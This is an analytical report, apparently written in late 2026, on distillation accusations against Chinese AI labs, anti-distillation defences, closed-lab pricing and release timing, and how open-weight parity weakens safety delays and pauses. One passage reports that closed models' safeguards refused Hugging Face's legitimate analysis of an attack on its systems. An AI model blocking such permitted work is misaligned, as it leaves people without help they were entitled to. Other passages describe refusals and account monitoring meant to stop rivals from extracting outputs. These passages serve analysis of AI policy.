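Anthropic's records are good evidence that someone collected the outputs, and its attribution is specific enough to take seriously, but Anthropic is a competitor and outsiders can't check its logs. There is less public evidence for the accusation over K3. Shen reports that AI researchers criticised the officials for offering none. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said a day earlier that the authorities were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. A watermark is usually a hidden pattern that a developer puts into a model's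 text. Such a pattern would be strong evidence of copying if the government published it.

K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of the answers he analysed, according to the Russian outlet The Insider. Florian Brand explained on Lambert's July podcast that models pick up this kind of identity in the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. So K3's training data very probably included text written by Claude. But that text could have come from the web or public datasets, where Claude's conversations are common, and a model can learn to use Claude's name from examples that teach it little else.

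Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's exchanges could have contained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same rate, Moonshot would have collected about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek just over one billion. MiniMax and Moonshot could then have had several times the text needed to distill R1, and DeepSeek less than a third of the amount needed. These estimates are rough because one agent task can involve dozens of exchanges that repeat much of the same text.

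Anthropic says that DeepSeek used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers, rather than write text to imitate, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts that this could work at full scale. He recalls that Thinking Machines used some 20 to 40 million attempts in a final round of reinforcement learning, and having a model like Fable grade them all would be slow and extremely expensive. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would cover less than 1% of such a run, but they could still have helped DeepSeek train or check its own grader.

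Neither Anthropic nor the American agencies have reported how much distillation improved any Chinese model. Anthropic says that the labs' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted. The September advisory goes further and calls distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement." CyberScoop says the agencies based this conclusion on the scale of the campaigns. But scale is a poor measure of how much the data helped, although it is a good sign of how much a company wanted it. Kratsios's own April memo was more modest, saying that the copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of the American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

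### Do K3's weaknesses point to distillation?

K3 came close to the best closed models on general tests but trailed them badly on cyberattacks. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain this pattern. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for offensive cyber work, so a dataset collected from Claude would contain plenty of programming but very little about exploiting software. The British and American institutes switched these blocks off in their tests, so they measured abilities that a lab collecting Claude's outputs could hardly have seen.

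Distillation is a plausible mechanism for catching up. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards stopped a rival developer that was trying to use the model to improve its own cyber capabilities. This shows that blocking a topic keeps a rival from getting outputs about it, but not that K3 got its other abilities from Claude.

K3's mathematics scores count against the idea that Claude's safeguards explain its weakness in cybersecurity. K3 was also far behind some closed models on the most advanced FrontierMath problems, and Anthropic has no comparable reason to block mathematics. In cybersecurity, K3 did worst on the hardest stages, where a model has to complete a long chain of steps. A general weakness at very hard problems would explain both results without the safeguards.

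Moonshot may also have chosen to train less on cybersecurity. Reinforcement learning needs realistic practice tasks with reliable checks, and a company that sells coding agents has more reason to build these tasks for web pages and office software than for breaking into browsers. This would produce the same uneven scores whether or not the company had used Claude's outputs.

The limits of the cyber tests could also have exaggerated the gap. K3's performance is therefore consistent with distillation but isn't much evidence for it. A better test would separate the cyber tasks that Claude answers for ordinary customers from those it refuses. If K3 did well on the first group and badly on equally difficult tasks in the second, a general lack of cybersecurity training would no longer explain the gap well.

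### Defences and what they cost

The most common defence against distillation is to show customers a summary instead of the raw reasoning trace. Javaheri and colleagues tested this defence on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They trained small student models on reasoning reconstructed from the summaries and answers that any customer can see. For the Claude and GPT models, they also compared these students with students trained on the full traces. After reinforcement learning, the two groups did about equally well on mathematics.

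In a similar experiment with an open-weight teacher, the students trained on reconstructed text were clearly behind at first, but reinforcement learning closed the gap on the harder tests. A lab that measured its defence straight after distillation, as earlier studies had done, would have thought that the summaries worked. Javaheri and colleagues had no access to students larger than 3 billion parameters in this experiment and deliberately avoided the best closed models, so their results may not apply fully to a large lab. Summaries still make a rival do extra work, and they help to stop models from leaking passwords and other private text. However, they also remove detail that would help honest customers find a model's mistakes.

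Other researchers have tried to keep the trace visible but make it bad training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes the probabilities from which the teacher picks each token. It favours tokens that the teacher finds plausible anyway but that would make a test student worse. The paper reports that students lost much more than the teacher did. Javaheri and colleagues repeated the idea with a small Qwen teacher and an even smaller student:

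| Strength of the alteration | Teacher's loss of performance | Student after distillation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Almost the same as with unaltered text |
| Mild | 30% | Almost the same as with unaltered text |
| High | 86% | Lasting damage |

The losses are relative, so a teacher that had solved 70% of the problems would solve 63% at the low setting. Few customers would accept that, and the developer would gain almost no protection from a rival that does its own reinforcement learning. At the high setting, the student stayed weak mainly because its teacher had become so bad.

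Altered traces can also be unpleasant to read. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling sometimes made a model switch languages in the middle of an English question, even though the model still got the answer right. A developer that checked only the answers would miss this problem. The paper argues that tests should also cover how fluent and usable the reasoning is.

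Newer methods try to do less harm to honest readers. *Information-Preserving Reformulation* rewrites the trace so that people can still follow it, and reports weaker student models at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of each trace and tries to make the changes hard to notice, because a rival that spotted them could discard the text. However, Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested a defence after further reinforcement learning. They also expect subtle alterations to be fragile, because rewording a text tends to destroy such patterns.

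Refusing all requests on a subject seems to work better, judging by Fable's cyber safeguards, but it can seriously harm customers who have good reasons to ask. According to Brand, when Hugging Face tried to analyse an attack on its systems in July 2026, the safeguards on GPT and Claude blocked its requests. It instead used Z.ai's GLM, a less capable model that accepted them.

Labs can also look for suspicious patterns across many requests. Anthropic has built tools that search for coordinated accounts and for attempts to draw out a model's reasoning. It has also tightened checks on its educational, security research and startup accounts, so some honest users now face more questions before getting access. Its February post gives no figures for how many campaigns the tools miss or how many ordinary customers they flag by mistake. Javaheri and colleagues think such monitoring is the most promising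 defence, but that it currently mostly catches distillation after the fact.

Each lab sees only its own customers, so competitors have a reason to cooperate. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about unauthorised copying in April 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to The Insider. ASIS International reports that the White House has promised to share what it knows with American companies and help them develop common practices. Lawfare found the government's measures underwhelming. Nobody has measured what the sharing has achieved. Anthropic named three labs in February and seven in September, which could reflect more distillation, better detection or both.

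Calling distillation "stealing" overstates how much contracts and the law protect the closed labs. OpenAI and Anthropic generally forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs without permission, but those terms are hard to enforce against a company in China. Several researchers Shen quoted pointed out that a model's output isn't copyrighted. Sanctions are a stronger threat, and Bessent said in July that the government could use them, but they would also affect American companies that host or use the models.

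The technology writer Ben Thompson, whose views Lambert discusses, wants to forbid terms of service that ban distillation. American developers could then legally do what they accuse Chinese labs of doing. Lambert likes the idea of legalizing distillation for American companies, but disagrees with Thompson about how much it helps.

### How much does it contribute?

American agencies call distillation the "core" of Chinese strategy, while Lambert thinks it can gain a lab a few months in a particular field. He accepts that Chinese labs use strong closed models to produce some of their fine-tuning data, and he thinks that in earlier generations a million good agent traces could have taken a lab most of the way to the frontier. He expects distillation to matter less now that labs do more of their training by reinforcement learning. Thompson thinks it matters more, because strong models can act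 as graders. The cost of grading millions of attempts is a good reason to side with Lambert, at least for the largest runs.

Epoch AI's view falls between these positions. It guesses that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. If distillation cut the compute needed to a quarter, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would still be at an effective disadvantage of 2.5 times.

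The evidence behind that guess is thin, as Epoch AI admits. Distilling R1 into Qwen models reduced the pretraining compute needed by several times on GPQA Diamond, but by orders of magnitude on mathematics. Olmo 3, an open model, beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's small models, which Epoch AI thinks are distilled from larger ones, do nearly as well as the originals in some comparisons. For example, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But small distilled models tend to contain less factual knowledge and may do better on well-known tests than in general use.

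The best model may not be the best teacher. Lambert says the strongest open collection of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old model by mid-2026 standards, and that many researchers have tried and failed to build a better collection with newer teachers. He isn't sure that fine-tuning an open model such as OLMo on real traces from Claude or Gemini would make it any smarter.

Brand describes an experiment that would settle much of this. A lab would fine-tune copies of one base model on equal amounts of text from different teachers, such as the latest Claude and an open-weight model two generations older, then give every copy the same reinforcement learning. Another copy given only the reinforcement learning would show how much distillation adds in total. The lab should repeat the experiment on several base models, since results on Qwen have misled researchers before, and use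 private tests in several subjects. It should also record how much extra reinforcement learning the weaker copies need to catch up, to measure how much compute a better teacher saves.

Brand doubts that a Chinese lab would publish such a result, because it would have to reveal how it had obtained the closed model's traces. Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could run the experiment without that problem, since each has its own models' full traces. The comparison between the two teachers matters most for competition. R1's licence allows anyone to train on the model's outputs, and newer open-weight models show their reasoning too. If a student learns almost as much from these open models as from Claude, even completely stopping other labs from training on Claude's outputs would do little to slow those that are catching up.

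## How do closed labs respond on price and release timing?

Even if closed labs could stop rivals from training on their models' outputs, they would still have to compete with open-weight models for customers. They can charge less or release better models sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic did both several times between R1's release and late 2026, but they were also competing with each other, and prices were already falling before R1.

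### January 2025

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI released o3-mini at $4.40, about twice R1's price. R1 didn't determine that release date. OpenAI had announced o3-mini on 20 December 2024 and said it would launch around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman wrote that the final version was ready and would ship in a couple of weeks.

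R1 might have affected o3-mini's price, which OpenAI hadn't published before R1 came out. But $4.40 was in line with OpenAI's earlier cuts. It was 63% less than the $12 OpenAI had charged for o1-mini, the model o3-mini replaced. OpenAI's output price had also fallen from $60 for the original GPT-4 in March 2023 to $10 for GPT-4o in 2024, before any open-weight reasoning model existed. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter.

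OpenAI didn't cut the price of o1, the model that R1 had matched. ScriptByAI's list of API prices still had it at $60 long afterwards. R1 may have affected access to o3-mini more than the price of o1. On 23 January, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini. At the time, DeepSeek was offering R1 free in its own app.

The stock market reacted later and more sharply. On 27 January, a week after DeepSeek published the weights, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, apparently because investors feared that labs would need fewer of its chips. It regained more than two-fifths of the loss the next day. DeepSeek's paper had been public all week, but its app had reached the top of Apple's US download chart over the weekend, so investors may have been reacting more to the publicity than to the paper.

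The fall in Nvidia's share price is poor evidence of harm to closed labs. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares, and cheaper models could lead people to use more AI and therefore more chips. Inc. Russia, citing Fortune, reports that Nvidia again lost almost $600 billion in market value after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. If that figure is right, the percentage loss was probably smaller than in 2025, because Nvidia had grown since then.

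### Prices in 2026

Moonshot charged more as its models came closer to matching the best closed ones. Kimi K2.6 cost $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens in April 2026, and K3 launched in July at $3 and $15. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described K3's prices as closer to Anthropic's mid-tier prices than to Moonshot's earlier deep discounts. In October, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10, a third less than K3, according to Exame's *Kimi K3.1 Pro chega com foco em programação e API mais barata* (2026).

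Closed labs' prices had fallen in the meantime. Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) gives these prices per million tokens on 25 November:

| Model | Input | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | Closed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | Closed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | Closed |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, introductory price | $2 | $10 | Closed |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | Closed |
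| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | Closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 | $10 | Open |
| Mistral Large 4 | $0.70 | $2.10 | Open |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | $0.66 | $1.98 | Open |

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro cost half as much per token as Opus 5.5, which it nearly matched on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the same as the mid-tier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. At list prices, a customer who was happy with one of those mid-tier models wouldn't save money by switching to K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek and Mistral were still far cheaper.

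OpenAI and Anthropic made most of their cuts within four months of K3's launch:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Output price before | Output price after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's smallest | $6 | $1.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra, its mid-tier model | $15 | $12 |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time | $30 | $20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | $20 | $10 |
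| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna, compared with GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.20 | $0.50 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, compared with Opus 5 | $25 | $20 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2, compared with Fable 5.1 | $50 | $40 |

Anthropic also cancelled a planned price rise for Sonnet 5 on 10 August. Google still intended to double the price of Gemini 4 Carbon on 1 December, so it apparently expected customers to pay more than they would for K3.1 Pro.

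### Why the closed labs cut prices

OpenAI made its July price cuts three days after the K3 weights came out. Terra's output price had matched K3's and was now $3 lower. CNA's *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* links the cuts to pressure from Chinese open-weight models, particularly Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and to customers' worries about their bills. Eastmoney's *降幅高达80%！OpenAI大砍两款AI模型价格 “Token价格战”升温* (2026) also cites competition from Google and Microsoft, which were promoting their own cheap models, and notes that OpenAI had released Terra and Luna only about three weeks before the cuts.

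OpenAI attributed its price cut to lower serving costs. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had improved the company's chip software, which cut deployment costs by 20%. Sol had also increased token generation speed by more than 15% through speculative decoding, in which a process that uses less compute drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together.

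If these savings are separate and both lower the cost of a token, the new cost is 0.8 / 1.15, or about 70% of the old one. That would cover Terra's 20% price cut but not Luna's 80% cut. Either Luna had a large profit margin before the cut, OpenAI had savings it didn't describe, or it was willing to sell Luna at a loss. Competition explains Luna's cut better than Terra's, and customers had many cheap alternatives to a small model like Luna.

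The August cut to Sol may have had more to do with Anthropic. Sol's output price had been $30, above the $25 that Anthropic charged for Opus 5, and the cut brought it below that. Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* names both Anthropic and Chinese models as the competition. OpenAI presented the new price as a three-month offer, but a month later it released GPT-6 Sol at half the reduced price. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI again attributed the lower price to more efficient serving and better caching, which means storing text a model has already processed so that it can be reused at lower cost.

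OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have priced their top models in response to each other more than to Moonshot. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it charged $50 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic charged for Fable. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable's price to $40 on 9 November. By 25 November, Astra's price was also $40. Anthropic's cut came 17 days after Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, so that launch could have had some influence, but Fable had stayed at $50 for almost four months after K3's launch.

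Open weights also push prices down when several companies host the same model. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for V4 Flash in July 2026, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18, according to Mint. A host doesn't have to recover the cost of training the model, but it still pays for chips and electricity. Solvimon notes that an open-weight model takes as much computing power to run as a closed one of the same size, so openness lowers prices by removing profit margin, not by making the model cheaper to run. K3's licence limits this competition because large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot.

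### What a task costs

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. The cloud data company Snowflake compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 on 103 programming tasks. The models had to write code that worked in both Snowflake's database and another called DuckDB, and each had three attempts per task. The Decoder's *Snowflake CEO finds GLM-5.2 competitive with Opus 4.7* gives the results:

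| | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in three attempts | 66% | 67% |
| First attempts that succeeded | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| Tokens used | 860 million | 439 million |
| Price of new input, per million tokens | $1.40 | $5 |
| Price of cached input | $0.26 | $0.50 |
| Price of output | $4.40 | $25 |

Some of GLM-5.2's extra tokens came from needless checking. On one task, it made 411 tool calls in 24 minutes and failed all three attempts, while Opus solved the task with 49 calls in 9 minutes. Extra calls are expensive in long sessions. Snowflake's *Intelligence Efficiency in Action* explains that a basic agent rereads the whole conversation at every call, so the customer pays for the same text many times. GLM-5.2 averaged 99 runs per task and Opus 80. If these runs were calls to the model and each added the same amount of text, GLM-5.2 would have read about 53% more text than Opus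 with 24% more calls.

The effect on the bill depends on how many tokens were cached. If all the tokens had been output, GLM-5.2 would have cost $3,784 for the whole test and Opus $10,975. If all had been cached input, they would have cost $224 and $220. An agent that keeps rereading its history is closer to the cached case.

If 90% of the tokens were cached input, 8% new input and 2% output, GLM-5.2 would cost about $1.21 per attempt and Opus about $1.92. This mix is a guess, and the estimates exclude any cache storage charges. Since GLM-5.2 failed more often, the cost per successful attempt would be about $2.54 for GLM-5.2 and $3.57 for Opus. GLM-5.2 would therefore be about 29% cheaper per success, although its output tokens are priced 82% lower.

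Databricks, one of Snowflake's main competitors, found a similar saving. It tested models on its own codebase of several million lines, and GLM-5.2 statistically tied with the newer Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 cost $1.28 per task and Opus $1.94, a saving of 34%, according to The Decoder. Databricks planned to make GLM-5.2 its developers' everyday model. Both companies would benefit from cheaper models, but neither relied on public test questions that Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to answer.

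Open-weight models can cost more per task than closed ones. Solvimon cites Artificial Analysis measurements in which comparable tasks cost 50 to 70% more on K3 than on GPT-5.6, despite similar token prices, because K3 reasons at length on every request. K3 still cost much less than the most expensive closed models. Mint gives Artificial Analysis' average cost per task as $0.95 for K3, $2.75 for Fable and $0.04 for DeepSeek's best model. Solvimon also warns that Claude models since Opus 4.7 split text into about 30% more tokens than earlier ones, so the same text costs more even when the listed prices don't change.

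### Revenue and usage

Closed labs' revenue grew sharply while open-weight models were catching up. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, which projects its current income over a full year, above $65 billion in August 2026. Nearly all of Anthropic's growth came after it made its programming tool, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025. Cloutier and colleagues also claim that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. This is exaggerated, since companies were paying to use R1 within days, but it came out before AI agents were reliable enough to do much of the work that Anthropic now charges for.

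Open-weight models have since gained many more paying users. By August 2026, Fireworks, which mainly hosts open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, though OpenAI's volume may have grown by August.

Usage of labs' models can change quickly. In May 2026, customers of the marketplace OpenRouter used about as many tokens on the top Chinese labs' models as on the top American labs' models. In June, usage of the American models rose by two-thirds and usage of the Chinese models tripled, according to Mint. The Chinese labs' share of the combined total therefore rose from about 50% to 64%.

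Token shares exaggerate how much work and money moved. If Chinese models needed twice as many tokens per task, as GLM-5.2 did in Snowflake's test, they would have done about 47% of the tasks in June. If customers paid the output prices of GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7, Chinese models would have received about 24% of the spending. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily because they don't have to change supplier. Large companies that have contracts with Anthropic don't appear in these figures.

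Closed labs' revenue and open-weight usage can both rise if the two kinds of model do different work. Customers may move a task to an open-weight model once it has become routine, and pay closed labs for tasks that only the newest models do well. OpenAI's pricing fits this explanation. It cut Luna's price by 80% in July and left Sol's unchanged, then introduced Astra at a much higher price than Sol. DoorDash uses Kimi for simple tasks. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because they like Anthropic's software, although K3 scored higher on their own combination of tests.

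The loss of customers may also not show in closed labs' revenue yet. Spending on AI has grown so fast that it could hide a large loss of market share. If total spending triples while the closed labs' share falls from 90% to 60%, their revenue still doubles. Companies also need time to test a model and rebuild their tools around it, and when Cloutier and colleagues gave their figure for Anthropic, GLM-5.2 had been out for only two months and K3's weights for less than four weeks.

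The first explanation fits the evidence up to August better, because Anthropic was growing quickly at high prices even though its customers already had cheaper alternatives. But Databricks chose GLM-5.2 for its developers' everyday programming, and programming is Anthropic's main business. Programming may be becoming routine faster than closed labs can find new tasks to sell their models for.

Lower prices don't necessarily mean lower revenue. OpenAI said that a task that cost a dollar on the leading models a year earlier cost about six cents on Luna. Yet CNA reports that the cost of completing a task has been rising overall, as AI companies switch from flat subscriptions to charging by usage. After the July price cut, Luna's customers would have to use five times as many tokens to bring in the same revenue. Each customer's spending by type of task would show whether customers are moving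 routine work elsewhere or leaving altogether. The labs have those figures but don't publish them.

### Do matched labs release models sooner?

On the day Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025, Altman called R1 impressive and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is the most direct evidence that an open-weight model changed a closed lab's schedule, but he didn't say which releases, and OpenAI had already scheduled o3-mini.

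Closed labs have certainly sped up. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods and calculate the average time between releases by the leading closed labs:

| Period | Average time between releases |
|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022 to 2024 | 213 days |
| Reasoning models, 2024 to 2025 | 120 days |
| Agents, since late 2025 | 51 days |

The second period began with o1-preview, four months before R1, so the averages can't show what R1 changed. Labs have also found it easier to release improved versions of one model. Moonshot, for example, made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and now releases something every one to three months. If both open-weight and closed labs release models more often, better training methods could explain the faster pace as well as competition does.

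A shorter delay between finishing a model and releasing it would be a more direct sign of pressure. For OpenAI's GPT-4, the delay after training was 218 days. Cloutier and colleagues estimate 114 days for Fable, assuming that Anthropic finished training the closely related Mythos in mid-February 2026. That is about half as long, but these are only two models, from different companies, and one of the dates is a guess.

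Rivalry between the closed labs explains some release dates better than competition from open-weight models does. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol both came out on 22 September. Moonshot had published the K3 weights almost two months earlier and didn't launch K3.1 Pro until late October. Some of this timing is probably chance. If each company released seven models a year on random days, they would share a release date about once in seven years, but releases within two days of each other would be common.

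Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is the release most likely to have been a response to Moonshot, since it came out 17 days after K3.1 Pro. Anthropic could hardly have trained a new flagship in that time, but it could have brought forward the launch of one that was nearly ready. Fable 5.2 came 69 days after Fable 5.1, which had come 84 days after Fable 5, so a new version in early November was likely even without K3.1 Pro.

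Competition doesn't always make a lab release models faster. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted in September that OpenAI had fallen behind the pace of its rivals and of open-weight releases. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to hurry after K3, but it was also dealing with safety failures, which later led it to drop GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

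Customers can also turn to open-weight models when a closed one becomes unavailable. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within days customers everywhere lost access to it for about three weeks. Mint attributes this to the American government's hurried attempt to keep the model from non-citizens. Access returned around 1 July, which is probably why Moonshot's Randy Xian gave that date for Fable's public release when he replied to the distillation accusations.

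Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence on 16 June, during the suspension. LLM Stats (2026) compared it with Opus 4.8, the best Claude model still generally available. On FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, GLM-5.2 scored 74.4 and Opus 4.8 scored 75.1. Opus 4.8 won on most other tests, with its largest leads on programming tasks that take several hours. Even so, Anthropic's customers, who had temporarily lost access to a better model, could now download one that came close to Opus 4.8.

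The suspension led many companies to examine how much they depended on a single lab, according to Mint. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technologist, called it a "shot across the bow". Some companies experimented with open-weight models, which they could get from several hosts or run on their own servers. They could also have protected themselves by signing up with a second closed lab, but another American government order could affect OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

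Nobody has measured how many customers changed models because of the suspension. Usage of Chinese models on OpenRouter tripled that month, but GLM-5.2 would have attracted users anyway. Daily figures for the period between the suspension and 16 June would help separate the two causes. Anthropic's revenue kept growing through the summer, so most companies that tried an alternative probably didn't leave altogether.

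Open-weight models can become unavailable too. Moonshot had to stop taking subscribers after K3's launch, and China has proposed limits on exporting the most capable weights. Inc. Russia reports that the registration rules don't apply retroactively to weights Moonshot had already published, such as K3's. A company that wants protection from both governments therefore needs its own copy of the weights and servers large enough to run them.

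## What does parity do to safety pauses and restrictions?

Labs, like governments, sometimes keep closed models from customers, either by delaying a release or by limiting who can use a model's most dangerous capabilities. If anyone can download a similar model a few months later, the lab has given up revenue without preventing the danger.

### What a delay costs and what it buys

A safety delay uses up a larger share of a lab's lead when that lead is short. A lab that is 24 months ahead of open-weight developers can spend six months on safety work and still sell the model for 18 months before a free equivalent appears. A lab that is six months ahead would have no lead left after the same work. Its delay would also prevent at most six months of misuse, because the free equivalent would then be available.

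Clark also argues that most AI safety plans assume a few companies run the powerful models and can screen customers or block requests. Nobody can do that for a model like Kimi K3 once people run it on their own machines.

A delay of a few months can still be valuable if people use it to repair what the model could attack. Withholding a model is also easier to reverse than publishing its weights, because a developer can't take published weights back.

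Withholding a model may also lengthen the gap. If followers train on closed models' outputs, as American labs allege, a model that no outsider can query leaves them nothing to train on. Nobody has measured how much this would slow them down.

### Six months for defenders

The British AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. This gives defenders "a short window to prepare", it wrote in a passage Clark quotes. They have to find the flaws that the new model can exploit, write fixes and get people to install them.

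A rough calculation shows how much the length of the window matters. Suppose defenders get early access to a closed model and use it to find a set of flaws at a steady rate over six months. Each fix takes two months to write. After that, half of the computers that still lack the fix install it each month. These numbers are invented, but they give the following results:

| Months until an open-weight model can find the same flaws | Share of the flaws that an average computer is protected against |
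|---|---|
| 4 | 15% |
| 6 | 44% |
| 7 | 60% |
| 10 | 94% |

The institute's earlier estimate of the gap, for most of 2025, was six to ten months. In this example, shortening the gap to four to seven months lowers the protection from 44–94% to 15–60%. The first months do little good because hardly any fixes have reached users, so losing two or three later months can remove most of the benefit.

The example leaves out that many old machines never get updates, and that a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. But K3 was much weaker at the hardest cyber tasks than the average gap suggests, so defenders may have longer to prepare for the most sophisticated attacks. The window also starts only when defenders get access to the model, so a lab that keeps a model entirely to itself delays attackers without helping defenders fix flaws.

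Open weights can also help defenders. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model for help in dealing with the attack on its systems because closed models had refused.

### A model of racing and safety

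*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the incentive to cut corners on safety when several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

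A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for enmity. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can draw level only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects s(1 − e). Staying behind is at least as good as long as

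s ≤ Δ/e,

so the leader can afford a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows 80% safety. A lead of 0.1 allows only 20%, and the probability of disaster rises from 20% to 80%.

The paper's most surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, its formulas give these average risks:

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster |
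|---|---|
| Neither its own capability nor its rival's | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

Teams that learn the race is close cut their safety, and teams that learn they are far ahead can't offset this because they would have chosen maximum safety without the information. At other values of e and μ, teams that know only their own capability can run a higher risk than teams that also know their rivals' capabilities, but the safest of the three cases is always the one in which teams know neither.

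Some of this fits competition with open-weight developers well. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so the leading labs can measure how close a follower has come once it releases one. American and Chinese officials also describe each other's progress as a threat, which suggests high enmity. But information flows mainly one way, because closed labs can hide their unreleased models.

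The argument about the size of the leader's lead applies less well to open-weight models. In the mathematical model, only the leader's gap to the second team matters, and OpenAI and Anthropic have usually been each other's nearest rival. They launched Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra within two days of each other, when the best open-weight model was months behind on general tests. If another closed lab is already almost level with the leader, an open-weight model that moves from six months behind to three doesn't reduce the leader's lead.

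Other assumptions in the mathematical model fit AI labs badly. Its teams race only once, but AI labs sell many models in succession, so a lab that loses ground in September can recover in November. Teams that lose the race are harmless, while an open-weight model in third place can still help attackers. Safety never helps a team win, but a real lab can gain customers by selling an agent that reliably follows instructions. The teams' capabilities are also independent, whereas real followers learn from the leaders' papers and perhaps from their models' outputs.

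### What the labs' policies say about rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. The policy already allowed for exceptions before R1 came out. The 2023 version allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless race by a rogue state. The October 2024 version said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

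Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further by dropping Anthropic's promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). This closely resembles the race model's result that a team with a small lead can't take many safety precautions without risking that lead. But open-weight models were still months behind in February, so Anthropic probably had other closed labs in mind.

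OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months after R1. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

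A strong open-weight model could easily trigger this clause because users can remove its safeguards, but the last two conditions would still limit OpenAI's response. A rival's release of dangerous weights might justify letting more customers ask cyber questions, but not lifting all restrictions for everyone.

### What the labs did in 2026

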